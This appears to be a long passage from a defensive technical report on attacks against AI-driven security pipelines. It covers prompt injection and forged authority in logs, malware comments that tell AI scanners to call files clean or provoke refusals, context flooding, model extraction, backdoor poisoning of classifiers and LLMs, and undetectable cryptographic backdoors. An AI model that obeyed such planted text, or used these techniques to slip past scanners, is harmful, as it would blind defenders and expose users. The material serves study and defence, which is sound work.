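The direct override, the best-known form of prompt injection, was therefore among the weakest. Pandey and Bhujang think that model developers have trained against its familiar wording. The zeros also serve as a rough control, since every test included planted text. They suggest that gpt-4o-mini could recognise these attacks, and that the planted text caused the failures in other rows. The disguised override repeats the direct override with a prefix, so its failure doesn't show how the model would handle text that was really encoded.

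Averaged over all combinations of task and text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages give equal weight to kinds of text that rarely worked, which an attacker would drop. If the attacker uses the most successful kind for each task, the average is 68% with no defence, 43% with tags, 26% with the filter and 30% with fixed answers. The defences still help considerably, but the filter now has the lowest rate. Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because the main rates have margins of error of 7 to 9 percentage points.

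### Why summaries were weakest and fixed answers failed

Summarising a log entry involves more choices than labelling it, which takes only one. The model has to choose which evidence to mention, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and planted text can influence each choice. Forged structure seems to work because it looks like the end of the evidence, and a reassuring summary is a likely continuation after an apparent end of log and a benign verdict. In one example, the page address contained an unmistakable SQL injection followed by a forged ending, and gpt-4o-mini described the entry as routine application traffic.

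Part of the gap between tasks comes from the scoring, since a summary could fail in more ways than a label could. In the test with the 96% success rate, the researchers found no outputs with an explicit benign label. Their example of a successful attack does call the entry benign, so the count presumably covered only formal labels. Software that checks the summaries for the word "benign" in a verdict field would have missed nearly all of these failures. An analyst who read only the summary would have missed them too.

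Fixed answers limit what the model can write, but they act too late to change how it weighs the evidence. Suppose software lets the model choose only from a set $A$ of permitted answers. Its probability of giving answer $y$ after reading text $x$ becomes

$$P_A(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in A} P(y' \mid x)}.$$

Restricting the model to permitted answers divides the probability of each by the same number, so the odds of "benign" to "malicious" don't change. If a planted sentence has raised those odds from 1:50 to 2:1, they stay at 2:1. Pandey and Bhujang fitted the answer into its template after the model had produced it, which doesn't undo the planted sentence's influence either.

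The restriction made one attack more effective. False claims of authority got 15% of malicious entries labelled benign when tags were the only defence and 33% when the researchers added fixed answers, a difference too large to be sampling error. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that, when the model has few answers to choose from, its deference to the supposed administrator leads it to choose "benign" more often. They did not test that explanation separately.

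These results come from one older model and synthetic logs. The researchers generated entries in the format of two public datasets, but real logging systems shorten fields, alter characters and add details, any of which could make a planted sentence less or more effective. The simulated attacker couldn't see the model's answer and try again. The model also had no tools, whereas an agent might carry out a planted command. Pandey and Bhujang don't report how many of the 80 harmless entries the model flagged under each defence, so the defences may cause false alarms that the table doesn't show.

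Such figures can go out of date quickly, as the study's own results show. The researchers also built a simulated analyst, using success rates from earlier publications on prompt injection. It predicted that direct overrides would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign with no defence, but the actual figure for gpt-4o-mini was 0%. Newer models could change the ranking of techniques just as much, in either direction.

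### Text addressed to AI tools in real malware

Malware authors also plant instructions in their own files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports on 84 malware samples that contain text meant to influence automated analysis. Fetterman's employer, Cisco's threat-research group Talos, collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026 and sorts them into four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

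FRUITSHELL, the earliest, is a short script for Windows that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. It opens with a two-line comment, which has no effect when the script runs. In the comment, the author tells AI tools that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so.

Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. None of the nine is a variant of FRUITSHELL, so the actors seem to have copied the comment by itself. Some copied text may come from professional security testers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one evasion text to a red-team instructor, who teaches authorised attack testing. The text turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed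 use by attackers.

*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the tool Talos uses to search for these samples. It examines metadata, such as text strings extracted from a file, sandbox reports and antivirus labels, without needing to download or run the malware. One of its up to 24 search filters looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. The tool finds examples quickly, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common the technique is because it finds only wording that somebody thought to look for and counts files rather than infected machines.

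According to Fetterman, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This is the most direct evidence that text from real malware can sway a language model, but it is hard to interpret. The results summary that opens his post omits the models, the prompts and the number of runs, all of which would affect the figure. The other techniques did worse, and a rate per test run doesn't measure how many of the 84 samples got past a company's scanner.

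Fetterman's claim that planted text is always detectable, because the model can only read it as plain text, also seems too optimistic. A defender can easily search for a comment that ten scripts share word for word, but the next author can reword it, and a filter then has to recognise the intent. His stronger advice is to build tools that treat text inside a sample only as evidence. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, telling gpt-4o-mini to do this helped but did not solve the problem.

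A planted instruction that fails can give the defender another reason to distrust the file, as with the malware that Check Point found in June 2025. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the sample was apparently a prototype or an isolated component, and its direct override failed against some language models. When Check Point ran the sample through its own AI analysis system, the model flagged the file as malicious and detected the attempted prompt injection.

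### How a safety refusal can stop an analysis

Some attackers now try to stop the model from giving any verdict, instead of asking it for a clean one. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a malware loader that only this group uses. The attackers had written a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon in one of the script's comments.

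Developers train language models to decline such requests. In a code scanner, the attacker's request arrives in the same file as the code the model is supposed to inspect. A model that doesn't separate the two may decline the request. The scanner's software then receives a refusal instead of a verdict, and the model may never have assessed the malicious code further down.

The harm from a refusal, as from any missing answer, depends on whether the pipeline fails closed. A program that only looks for the word "malicious" in the model's answer won't find it in a refusal, and may pass the file.

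Better training against planted instructions should weaken false claims of authority, which work only if the model accepts them. An induced refusal, however, exploits training that developers want to keep, and a model that refuses more readily is easier to block this way. The pipeline's owner could choose a model that refuses less often, but would lose some protection against misuse. A simpler defence is to ensure that the pipeline never treats a refusal as a pass.

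ESET's advice follows the same reasoning. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), ESET says companies should know exactly what their tool inspects and what happens when it refuses or can't finish. ESET also says they should never let a single language model decide whether code is safe, and should treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks.

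The trick appeared before ESET named it. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) covered a similar case in June, in which forbidden text came before the malicious code. The trick works best against a scanner that sends the beginning of each file to a language model without marking it as untrusted. It doesn't affect older methods, such as searching for known patterns or observing what the program does, so the danger is greatest where a language model screens files first and determines whether other tools examine them.

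ESET mentions related finds in public repositories, where programmers download ready-made packages of code. The security company Socket found malicious Python packages with forged system instructions and forbidden content placed before the harmful code. In the same broader campaign, StepSecurity found instructions for any model reading the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

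These discoveries show only that attackers have tried the technique. The comment in UAC-0099's script suggests that the group expected an AI scanner, just as it had checked for conventional analysis tools in other recent attacks. But the comment doesn't show that the target used such a scanner or that one stopped working. The measured successes, including Talos's 35% and Pandey and Bhujang's rates, come from researchers' own tests. Successes in real attacks would be hard to observe, because a file that the scanner passes raises no alert and may never reach an analyst. A shortage of documented cases would therefore be weak evidence that the technique fails.

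### Flooding and dilution

An attacker can also defeat a language model by giving it too much to read, even if none of the text is meant to persuade it. The best data come from Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) of 29 April, although the research was meant to study planted text. In March, Cloudflare's threat-intelligence team found an unusual script among the Workers, small programs that customers run on Cloudflare's servers. It contained thousands of lines of notices in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate.

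The team took 100 Workers it had already confirmed were malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and proxies. It inserted between 1 and 1,000 similar notices at random points in each, then asked seven language models whether the script was malicious. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but describes three as frontier models and four as faster and cheaper. The table shows the share of scripts each model caught.

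| Model | No notices | 20 notices | 1,000 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty notices badly affected only one of the seven models, which had been the best and fell to the level of the others. With 1,000 notices, five of the seven caught more scripts than before, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious. The language of the notices sometimes mattered too. The third of the cheaper models caught 68% of scripts with 1,000 English notices and 82% with 1,000 Russian ones. But every script in the test was malicious, so the higher rates may only mean that the models became more likely to flag any code containing such notices, including legitimate code.

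Cloudflare gives more prominence to a different result. When the notices made up less than 1% of a file, the models caught 53.3% of scripts, compared with 67.3% of unaltered ones, and the report concludes that attackers do best by adding few notices. Its own data suggest that file size could explain the drop instead. Twenty notices totaling 10 kilobytes would make up 9% of a file that started at 100 kilobytes, but only 0.3% of one that started at 3 megabytes. The files with less than 1% of notices are therefore mostly large, and the models did badly on large files even without notices.

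| File size | Scripts | Caught, no notices | Caught, 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Weighted by the number of scripts in each group, detection is about 67% both with no notices and with twenty. The apparent advantage of using notices sparingly therefore seems to come mostly from file size. In the largest files, the notices may have helped the attacker slightly, but most of the attacker's advantage came from the files' size.

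A language model can miss malicious code in a large file for two reasons. First, the file may exceed the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can read at once, so software has to cut it. The windows in Cloudflare's test held between 376 kilobytes and 2.8 megabytes of code, so every file over 3 megabytes was cut before any model read it, and the malicious lines may have been in the missing part. Second, the malicious lines may fit in the window but sit among thousands of lines from ordinary software libraries, where the model overlooks them. Cloudflare also reports seeing this but gives no separate detection rate for it, and the two causes can't be told apart in the figures for the largest files.

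A pipeline can deal with the length limit by splitting the file, or by refusing to approve a file that the model has read only in part. Dilution is harder to deal with because the software has to work out which code the attacker wrote and which came from a library. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis, which would remove both its own notices and UAC-0099's request. But the library code that hides a malicious script is working code, so removing comments leaves it in place.

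With 1,000 or more notices, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or declined to answer, although the test was not designed to cause refusals. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from the counts behind its 53.3% and 67.3% figures, so a pipeline that recorded such answers as clean would have caught fewer scripts than those rates suggest. Cloudflare also reports 18,400 calls to the models, but running 23 versions of each of 100 scripts through seven models takes only 16,100. Eight models would account for the difference, so the pooled figures may include one that is missing from the comparison of models.

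Attackers have begun to use long inputs deliberately. ESET describes a case in npm, the main repository for JavaScript code. A package's author repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times ahead of a malicious script, apparently to fill the context window before the model reached the script.

Sublime Security found the same idea applied to email, in phishing messages with hidden padding, although the company had not seen the tactic succeed. Sublime's Luke Wescott told IT Brew that he first noticed it about three months before their interview. Hidden text can also carry instructions. In July 2025, IT Brew reported on a command in zero-size font that made an email program's summary feature show the reader a false security alert.

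Defenders have exploited the same credulity in attackers' AI agents by planting decoys such as fake passwords. In *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, a sponsored interview with Kantrowitz, the chief executive of the security company Horizon3 claimed that AI attackers took such decoys 92% of the time, compared with 37% for expert humans.

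## Protecting the model's weights, files and training data

The attacks described so far work through the model's inputs. An attacker who can reach the model itself has more options. Stealing the weights, the stored values of the model's parameters, lets an attacker prepare white-box attacks in private, as Google's publication of Magika's parameters did for attacks on Gmail. Replacing the model file can change every verdict the pipeline gives. Tampering with the training data can plant a weakness that lasts at least until somebody retrains the model on clean data.

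### Keeping the weights secret

The usual standard for weight security is a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

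| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Access control comes first, because every extra copy of the weights and every person who can read them gives a thief another way to get them. Encryption protects a copy on a disk, but the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing removes much of that risk. The processor keeps the model's memory encrypted and isolated, even from the machine's administrator, and issues a signed report of which software it has loaded. A separate server releases the decryption key only if the report matches the approved software. An attacker who finds a bug in the approved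 software may still be able to steal the weights.

Limits on outbound data help protect large models because they take a long time to copy. If a language model's weights occupy 1 terabyte and the outgoing connection carries 10 megabits per second, copying them takes more than nine days, and the defenders may notice the traffic. A 10-megabyte malware classifier could be copied over the same connection in eight seconds. Many antivirus products also run their classifier on the customer's own computer, so an attacker can buy a copy. The owner of such a classifier should assume that attackers have its weights.

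*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the level developers now meet is not publicly stated anywhere, and that some weights still sit on researchers' laptops. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns level 5 into requirements for data centres, appeared only in May 2026, so an earlier claim to meet level 5 would have had no detailed standard behind it. A security team that rents a language model over the internet therefore largely has to trust its supplier to protect the weights.

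RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach from weights to the know-how behind a model, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The list of features a malware detector uses would be this kind of secret, and several attacks on detectors depend on knowing it.

### Copying a model by querying it

An attacker can also rebuild a model from its answers. The simplest case is a linear classifier with $d$ features, which turns a weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

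$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} = w \cdot x + b.$$

The second equation lets the attacker turn every score back into a weighted sum. Suppose a file with none of the features scores 0.12. Its weighted sum is about −2, so $b$ is about −2. If a file with only the first feature scores 0.73, its sum is about 1, so the first weight is about 3. With real files, the attacker can't choose the features one at a time, but any $d + 1$ files with sufficiently different features give enough equations to solve for all the weights. Copying a linear detector with 11,912 features, the most in the Android study described earlier, would take 11,913 queries. Neural networks and decision trees don't reduce to linear equations, so the attacker usually trains a stand-in on the target's answers.

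Hiding the confidence score slows an attacker who is trying to extract the model's parameters. A bare verdict of "malicious" or "harmless" carries at most one bit of information, so determining each of the 11,913 parameters to 10 bits of precision would take at least 119,130 verdicts. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, that would take about four months from one account, but an attacker with 100 accounts would finish in two days.

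However, few attackers need the whole model. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only the verdicts of antivirus engines to find the individual bytes that made them flag a file. Their program overwrites part of the file and resubmits it. If the engine no longer flags the file, the overwritten part contains a decisive byte, and the program repeats the process on smaller and smaller parts. A 1-megabyte file has about $2^{20}$ bytes, so halving the search area each time takes about 20 queries. The average across 13 real antivirus engines was 19.2 queries.

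Recent results also suggest that query limits protect security classifiers only weakly. For example, McFadden and colleagues' attack on Android detectors needed an average of only 7.4 verdicts per file. A limit strict enough to stop that would inconvenience ordinary customers. Limits are still worth having because they make it harder to copy the whole model. Logging queries helps too, since a long series of nearly identical files from one account is a sign of probing.

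### Model files that can run code

A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats can also contain code. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and the program that opens the file carries them out. These instructions can include function calls, so an attacker can write a "model" that starts another program as soon as someone loads it. Some models also come with separate Python files that the loading software will run if the user allows it.

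Safer formats such as safetensors hold only arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, so a correctly written loader has no code to execute. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, still read pickle files but by default refuse function calls outside a permitted list. A team that must use an untrusted pickle file can open it on an isolated machine and convert it there. None of these measures helps if the numbers themselves are wrong, so an attacker can still store a sabotaged classifier in a safe format.

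### Signing a model, step by step

Digital signatures let the pipeline detect a swapped file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a specification and a tool for signing models.

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different one.
2. The tool lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
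3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, giving a signature $s = \text{Sign}(sk, \text{manifest})$.
4. Before loading the model, the pipeline uses the matching public key to check $s$, and confirms that the key belongs to the expected publisher.
5. The pipeline recomputes the hash of every file and compares it with the manifest. If anything differs or is missing, it refuses to load the model.

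If an attacker changes the weights, their hash no longer matches the one in the signed manifest, and the attacker can't sign a corrected manifest without the private key. The pipeline has to load the exact bytes it checked, because an attacker could otherwise swap the file after the check and before it is loaded.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the model is accurate or that its training data were clean. If a publisher unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and signs the result, the backdoored model will still pass signature verification. An old signed model will pass too. Unless the pipeline also checks the version, an attacker can replace this month's malware classifier with last year's signed version, which misses newer malware.

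### The backdooring of LiteLLM

Signatures on model files don't protect the software around them. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single way to call many companies' language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of it to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched the machine it ran on for secrets, including cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to other machines. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. The maintainers say the exposure lasted about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but their advice covers anyone who installed the package up to 16:00.

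The first altered version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, had the malicious code in one of the package's own source files. Version 1.82.8 added a second file. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, relayed reports the same day that the second file ran automatically whenever the Python interpreter started, so any Python program on an affected machine could set off the theft, even one that never used LiteLLM. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, people noticed the attack because a bug in the malware started endless copies of a process and crashed their machines. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer. The trade publication TechCentral identifies the attackers as a group tracked as TeamPCP.

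LiteLLM's maintainers believe the break-in began with Trivy, an already compromised security scanner in their build process. The attackers then apparently used stolen credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. The source code on GitHub remained clean. The maintainers based this account on initial evidence, and their investigation was still under way.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software and its dependencies, were not affected because the image fixes the exact version of each component. Users who requested the latest version from PyPI could receive the malicious one. Comparing the download with the public source code could have exposed the malicious file. Checking it against the hash listed on PyPI would not have, because PyPI would have listed the hash of the malicious file. The maintainers later compared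 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 Docker images with the source code and found all of them clean.

They also began signing their Docker images. Their instructions recommend fetching the public key from a specific commit, which cannot be changed. Using a version tag is more convenient, but the user then relies on the repository's settings to stop anyone from moving the tag. Someone who could move it could substitute their own key and make a malicious image pass verification.

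The reported malware stole secrets and was not designed to change a model's answers. But software that sits between a pipeline and its language models handles every prompt and answer, so malicious code there could alter both. Stolen cloud credentials might also give an attacker access to the model's storage, and a stolen signing key would let the attacker sign a replacement model. Limits on outbound data would also have helped, because a machine that can contact only approved addresses could not have sent its secrets to the imitation domain.

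### Correctly labelled files that plant a backdoor

Attackers can poison a malware classifier without breaking into its owner's systems if the owner trains it on files from public threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus engines label the files. According to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), security companies rely on these platforms because a good classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and the volume of harmless software makes it especially hard to cover.

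An intruder can also manipulate the training data through analysts' decisions. If a pipeline learns from the alerts that analysts close as harmless, the intruder can set off the same minor alert many times with activity that really is harmless. The analysts close each alert correctly, but the model may learn to ignore the pattern, which the intruder can then use for a real attack.

Severi and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't control the antivirus labels, so they poisoned the data with files whose labels were correct. The attacker chooses a trigger, a particular combination of feature values such as the file's size and a timestamp. They add it to harmless programs and submit these to the platform, where the antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. During training, the classifier comes to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker then adds the same trigger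 to malware so that the classifier will label it harmless too.

The researchers chose the trigger using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a model's score. They tested two classifiers, a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees called LightGBM, on a public dataset with 600,000 training files. When the attacker could set any feature, using 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and a trigger of 8 out of 2,351 features made LightGBM miss more than 97% of the triggered malware that it had caught before. Its accuracy on ordinary files barely changed.

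A real attacker has less freedom. The researchers' tool could reliably set only 17 features of a Windows program, and the altered malware still worked in 61–66% of cases. The table shows LightGBM's results under this restriction, with 6,000 poisoned files. The defence, an isolation forest, removes files from the training data if they look unusual on the 32 most important features.

| How the attacker chose the trigger | Triggered malware caught | Caught after the defence | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed |
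|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential features, rarest values | 59.4% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Influential features, common but uninformative values | 55.8% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| A combination found in real harmless files | 83.2% | 83.7% | 204 | 8,927 |

The defence removed every poisoned file when the trigger looked odd and almost none when it resembled ordinary software. But the ordinary-looking trigger was much weaker, and the classifier still caught 83% of the malware that carried it. An attacker who can't set many features therefore has to choose between a strong backdoor and a hidden one.

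The classifiers are now old, but researchers still treat the route as open. The 2025 survey *Security through the Eyes of AI* describes a later attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, whose trigger works only on the attacker's own family of malware. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) still lists crowdsourced feeds as an entry point for such attacks.

### Changing the labels themselves

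Yang and colleagues showed in September 2026 that attackers can sometimes control the labels on training files. Antivirus engines often rely on short byte patterns, while trained classifiers use more of the file. Overwriting a few bytes in a malicious file can make an engine label it clean while leaving the classifier's input almost unchanged. Adding a few bytes copied from malware can make an engine label a harmless program malicious. A classifier trained on either file with the engine's wrong label learns to misclassify the unaltered original.

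The first method made individual engines label an average of 91% of malicious files as clean. The second worked on 10 of the 13 engines, making them flag 86% of harmless files as malicious.

The researchers then chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless target files and made about 100 slightly different poisoned copies of each. They trained eight kinds of malware detector on the poisoned data, using labels from all 13 engines combined. On average, the detectors misjudged 92% of the original targets. Yang and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.06% per target, but the copies for all 60 targets made up 3.7% of the training data. With about 5 copies per target, or 0.22% of the data in total, the detectors still misjudged 56%.

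The combined labels came from engines that the researchers ran themselves. On VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 engines, altered harmless files went from no detections to an average of 26, well above the threshold of about 10 at which many dataset builders call a file malicious. But altered malware fell only from 52 detections to 29, so it would still have been labelled correctly. The demonstrated danger is therefore that an attacker could make classifiers flag a competitor's or a customer's legitimate software. The study also assumes that the victim collects all the poisoned copies and trains on them without removing near-duplicates.

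### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Language models learn from text on the public web, where attackers can also publish. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

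The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random points in the training data and repeated each run three times, for a total of 72 models.

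A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create a working backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. They counted an increase of 50 as a working backdoor, and the successful runs exceeded 200.

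The pattern held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, both since replaced by newer models, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack on Llama, because its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This may matter more to a security team than the pretraining result, since the team might fine-tune a model on its own past alerts. If the same pattern holds there, a large archive of genuine alerts would not weaken the effect of a few hundred planted ones.

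The study's largest model was small by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents can backdoor a finished commercial model. In a separate test of a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Gibberish is also easier to teach than a subtle habit such as calling one group's malware harmless. Even so, a trigger in a log line that made a triage model write gibberish would leave the pipeline without a verdict, much as a planted refusal does.

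### Provenance, filtering and held-out checks

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, when it arrived and who or what labelled it. The owner can use it to give less weight to public submissions and to remove everything from a source that later proves malicious, though it doesn't identify poisoned examples. Yang and colleagues recommend such records, along with limits on near-identical files and extra checks, such as a sandbox run, when antivirus engines disagree or suddenly change their verdict. These measures target the weak points of their attack, which needs many similar copies of each file. The researchers have not tested whether an attacker could evade these measures by varying the copies more.

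They tested six existing defences, most of which filter out files that look statistically unusual. With a defence in place, the detectors still misjudged 82% to 87% of the targets, compared with 92% without one. Such filters rely on poisoned files standing out, but these resembled ordinary software in everything except their labels.

A held-out check tests the trained model on data it hasn't seen. It is good at catching a general loss of accuracy, but targeted poisoning causes almost none. In Yang and colleagues' main test, the detectors' average F1 score fell only from 97.43% to 97.37%. A random test set is also poor at finding a trigger. If one ordinary file in a million contains the trigger, a test set of 200,000 files has an 18% chance of including at least one such file, and a single error would hardly attract attention.

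A fixed list of important files is more useful against targeted attacks. After every round of training, the owner can check how the model classifies the company's own programs and well-known malware, and investigate any change. One of Yang and colleagues' targets was the main program of Kaspersky's antivirus software, and with enough poisoned copies, all eight detectors classified it as malicious. Testing that program once on each detector would have revealed this. The list can't include malware that nobody has seen yet, so it offers little protection against a trigger saved for a future attack.

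### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

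Their first construction works for any classifier $h$ and uses digital signatures. The malicious trainer treats part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $\sigma$, and delivers this classifier instead:

$$\tilde{h}(m, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m, \\ h(m, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

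The trainer, who has the private key, can sign any input and so control the verdict. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find an input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which most of modern cryptography also requires. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who sees triggered inputs still can't make new ones. However, an inspector who opens the model might notice the part that checks signatures, because this construction does not hide it.

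The second construction withstands full inspection, but the proof covers only certain simple networks. One kind computes

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right),$$

where the trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. A malicious trainer draws the $g_i$ from a doctored source that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding a matching secret change to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the verdict. Even someone with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish this network from an honest one, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Some newer encryption methods rest on the same kind of assumption. This backdoor is easier to copy, since anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out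 the secret.

The theorem means that a classifier from an untrusted supplier could pass every available test and still contain such a backdoor. It doesn't show that commercial models contain these backdoors, and the second construction doesn't cover modern language models. Retraining may not remove a backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert a backdoored network into one that computes the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard method of training.

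They suggest two remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. The customer can demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with honestly generated random numbers. This takes a lot of computation and works only if the customer can specify the procedure. The customer can instead use randomised smoothing, the method behind some of the certificates described earlier. It disables any backdoor that needs only a small change to the input, but it reduces accuracy somewhat and suits malware scanning as poorly as those certificates do.

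An attacker who can only poison the training data seems to have less power than a malicious trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), an October preprint, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Suppose such training produces a model that reacts to triggered inputs and almost nothing else. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a trigger that is too complex for the defender to learn this way. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

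The argument doesn't cover a malicious trainer who tampers with the weights or the random numbers, or an attacker who optimises the poisoned inputs themselves. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs. In practice, these often come from investigating an attack that has already succeeded.

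## Adversarial testing

To learn how often planted text will sway a language model, the pipeline's owner has to attack the model and count the failures, because nobody can work out the rate from its parameters. The count depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries, and many published defences have looked strong because their developers tested them only against weak attacks.

### Planning and running a test

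A test starts with a description of the attacker. For the agent in the example pipeline, which can isolate a machine or close a case, the tester might assume an attacker who wants it to close the case on a real intrusion, knows the developer's instructions and defences, and can make 100 attempts per case. The number of attempts matters as much as what the attacker knows. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the defences, because a design that many people build and run is unlikely to stay secret.

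The tester then decides whether to attack one component or the whole pipeline. Attacking one component, such as the language model, takes little effort and shows exactly which step failed, but it can overstate or understate the risk. A forged note that fools the model may do no harm if other software escalates every file the scanner flags. Similarly, a scanner that does well in isolation is no help if the file never reaches it, as happened in the Gmail attack. It makes sense to look for weaknesses in the components first and then check which of them lead to a wrong action at the end of the pipeline.

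Adversarial tests should target the real model with its real instructions. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst predicted a 92% success rate for an attack that never worked on the actual model. The tests also need harmless inputs to measure the false-positive rate.

The best evidence of a successful attack is something that ordinary software can check, such as the tool call that closed the case. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) has such a check for each of its 21 test scenarios. In one, the model audits vendors, and the attacker wins if a particular vendor scores at least 70. However, some of these checks could miss a secret that the model revealed in the middle of a refusal.

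Scores that only approximate success are riskier, especially when an automated attacker is trying to raise them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacking program that repeated a phrase many times because the target then tended to echo it. This raised the program's score but provided no evidence about the defence, so the researchers checked successful attacks by hand. If the pipeline doesn't fail closed, a refusal should also count as a success for the attacker.

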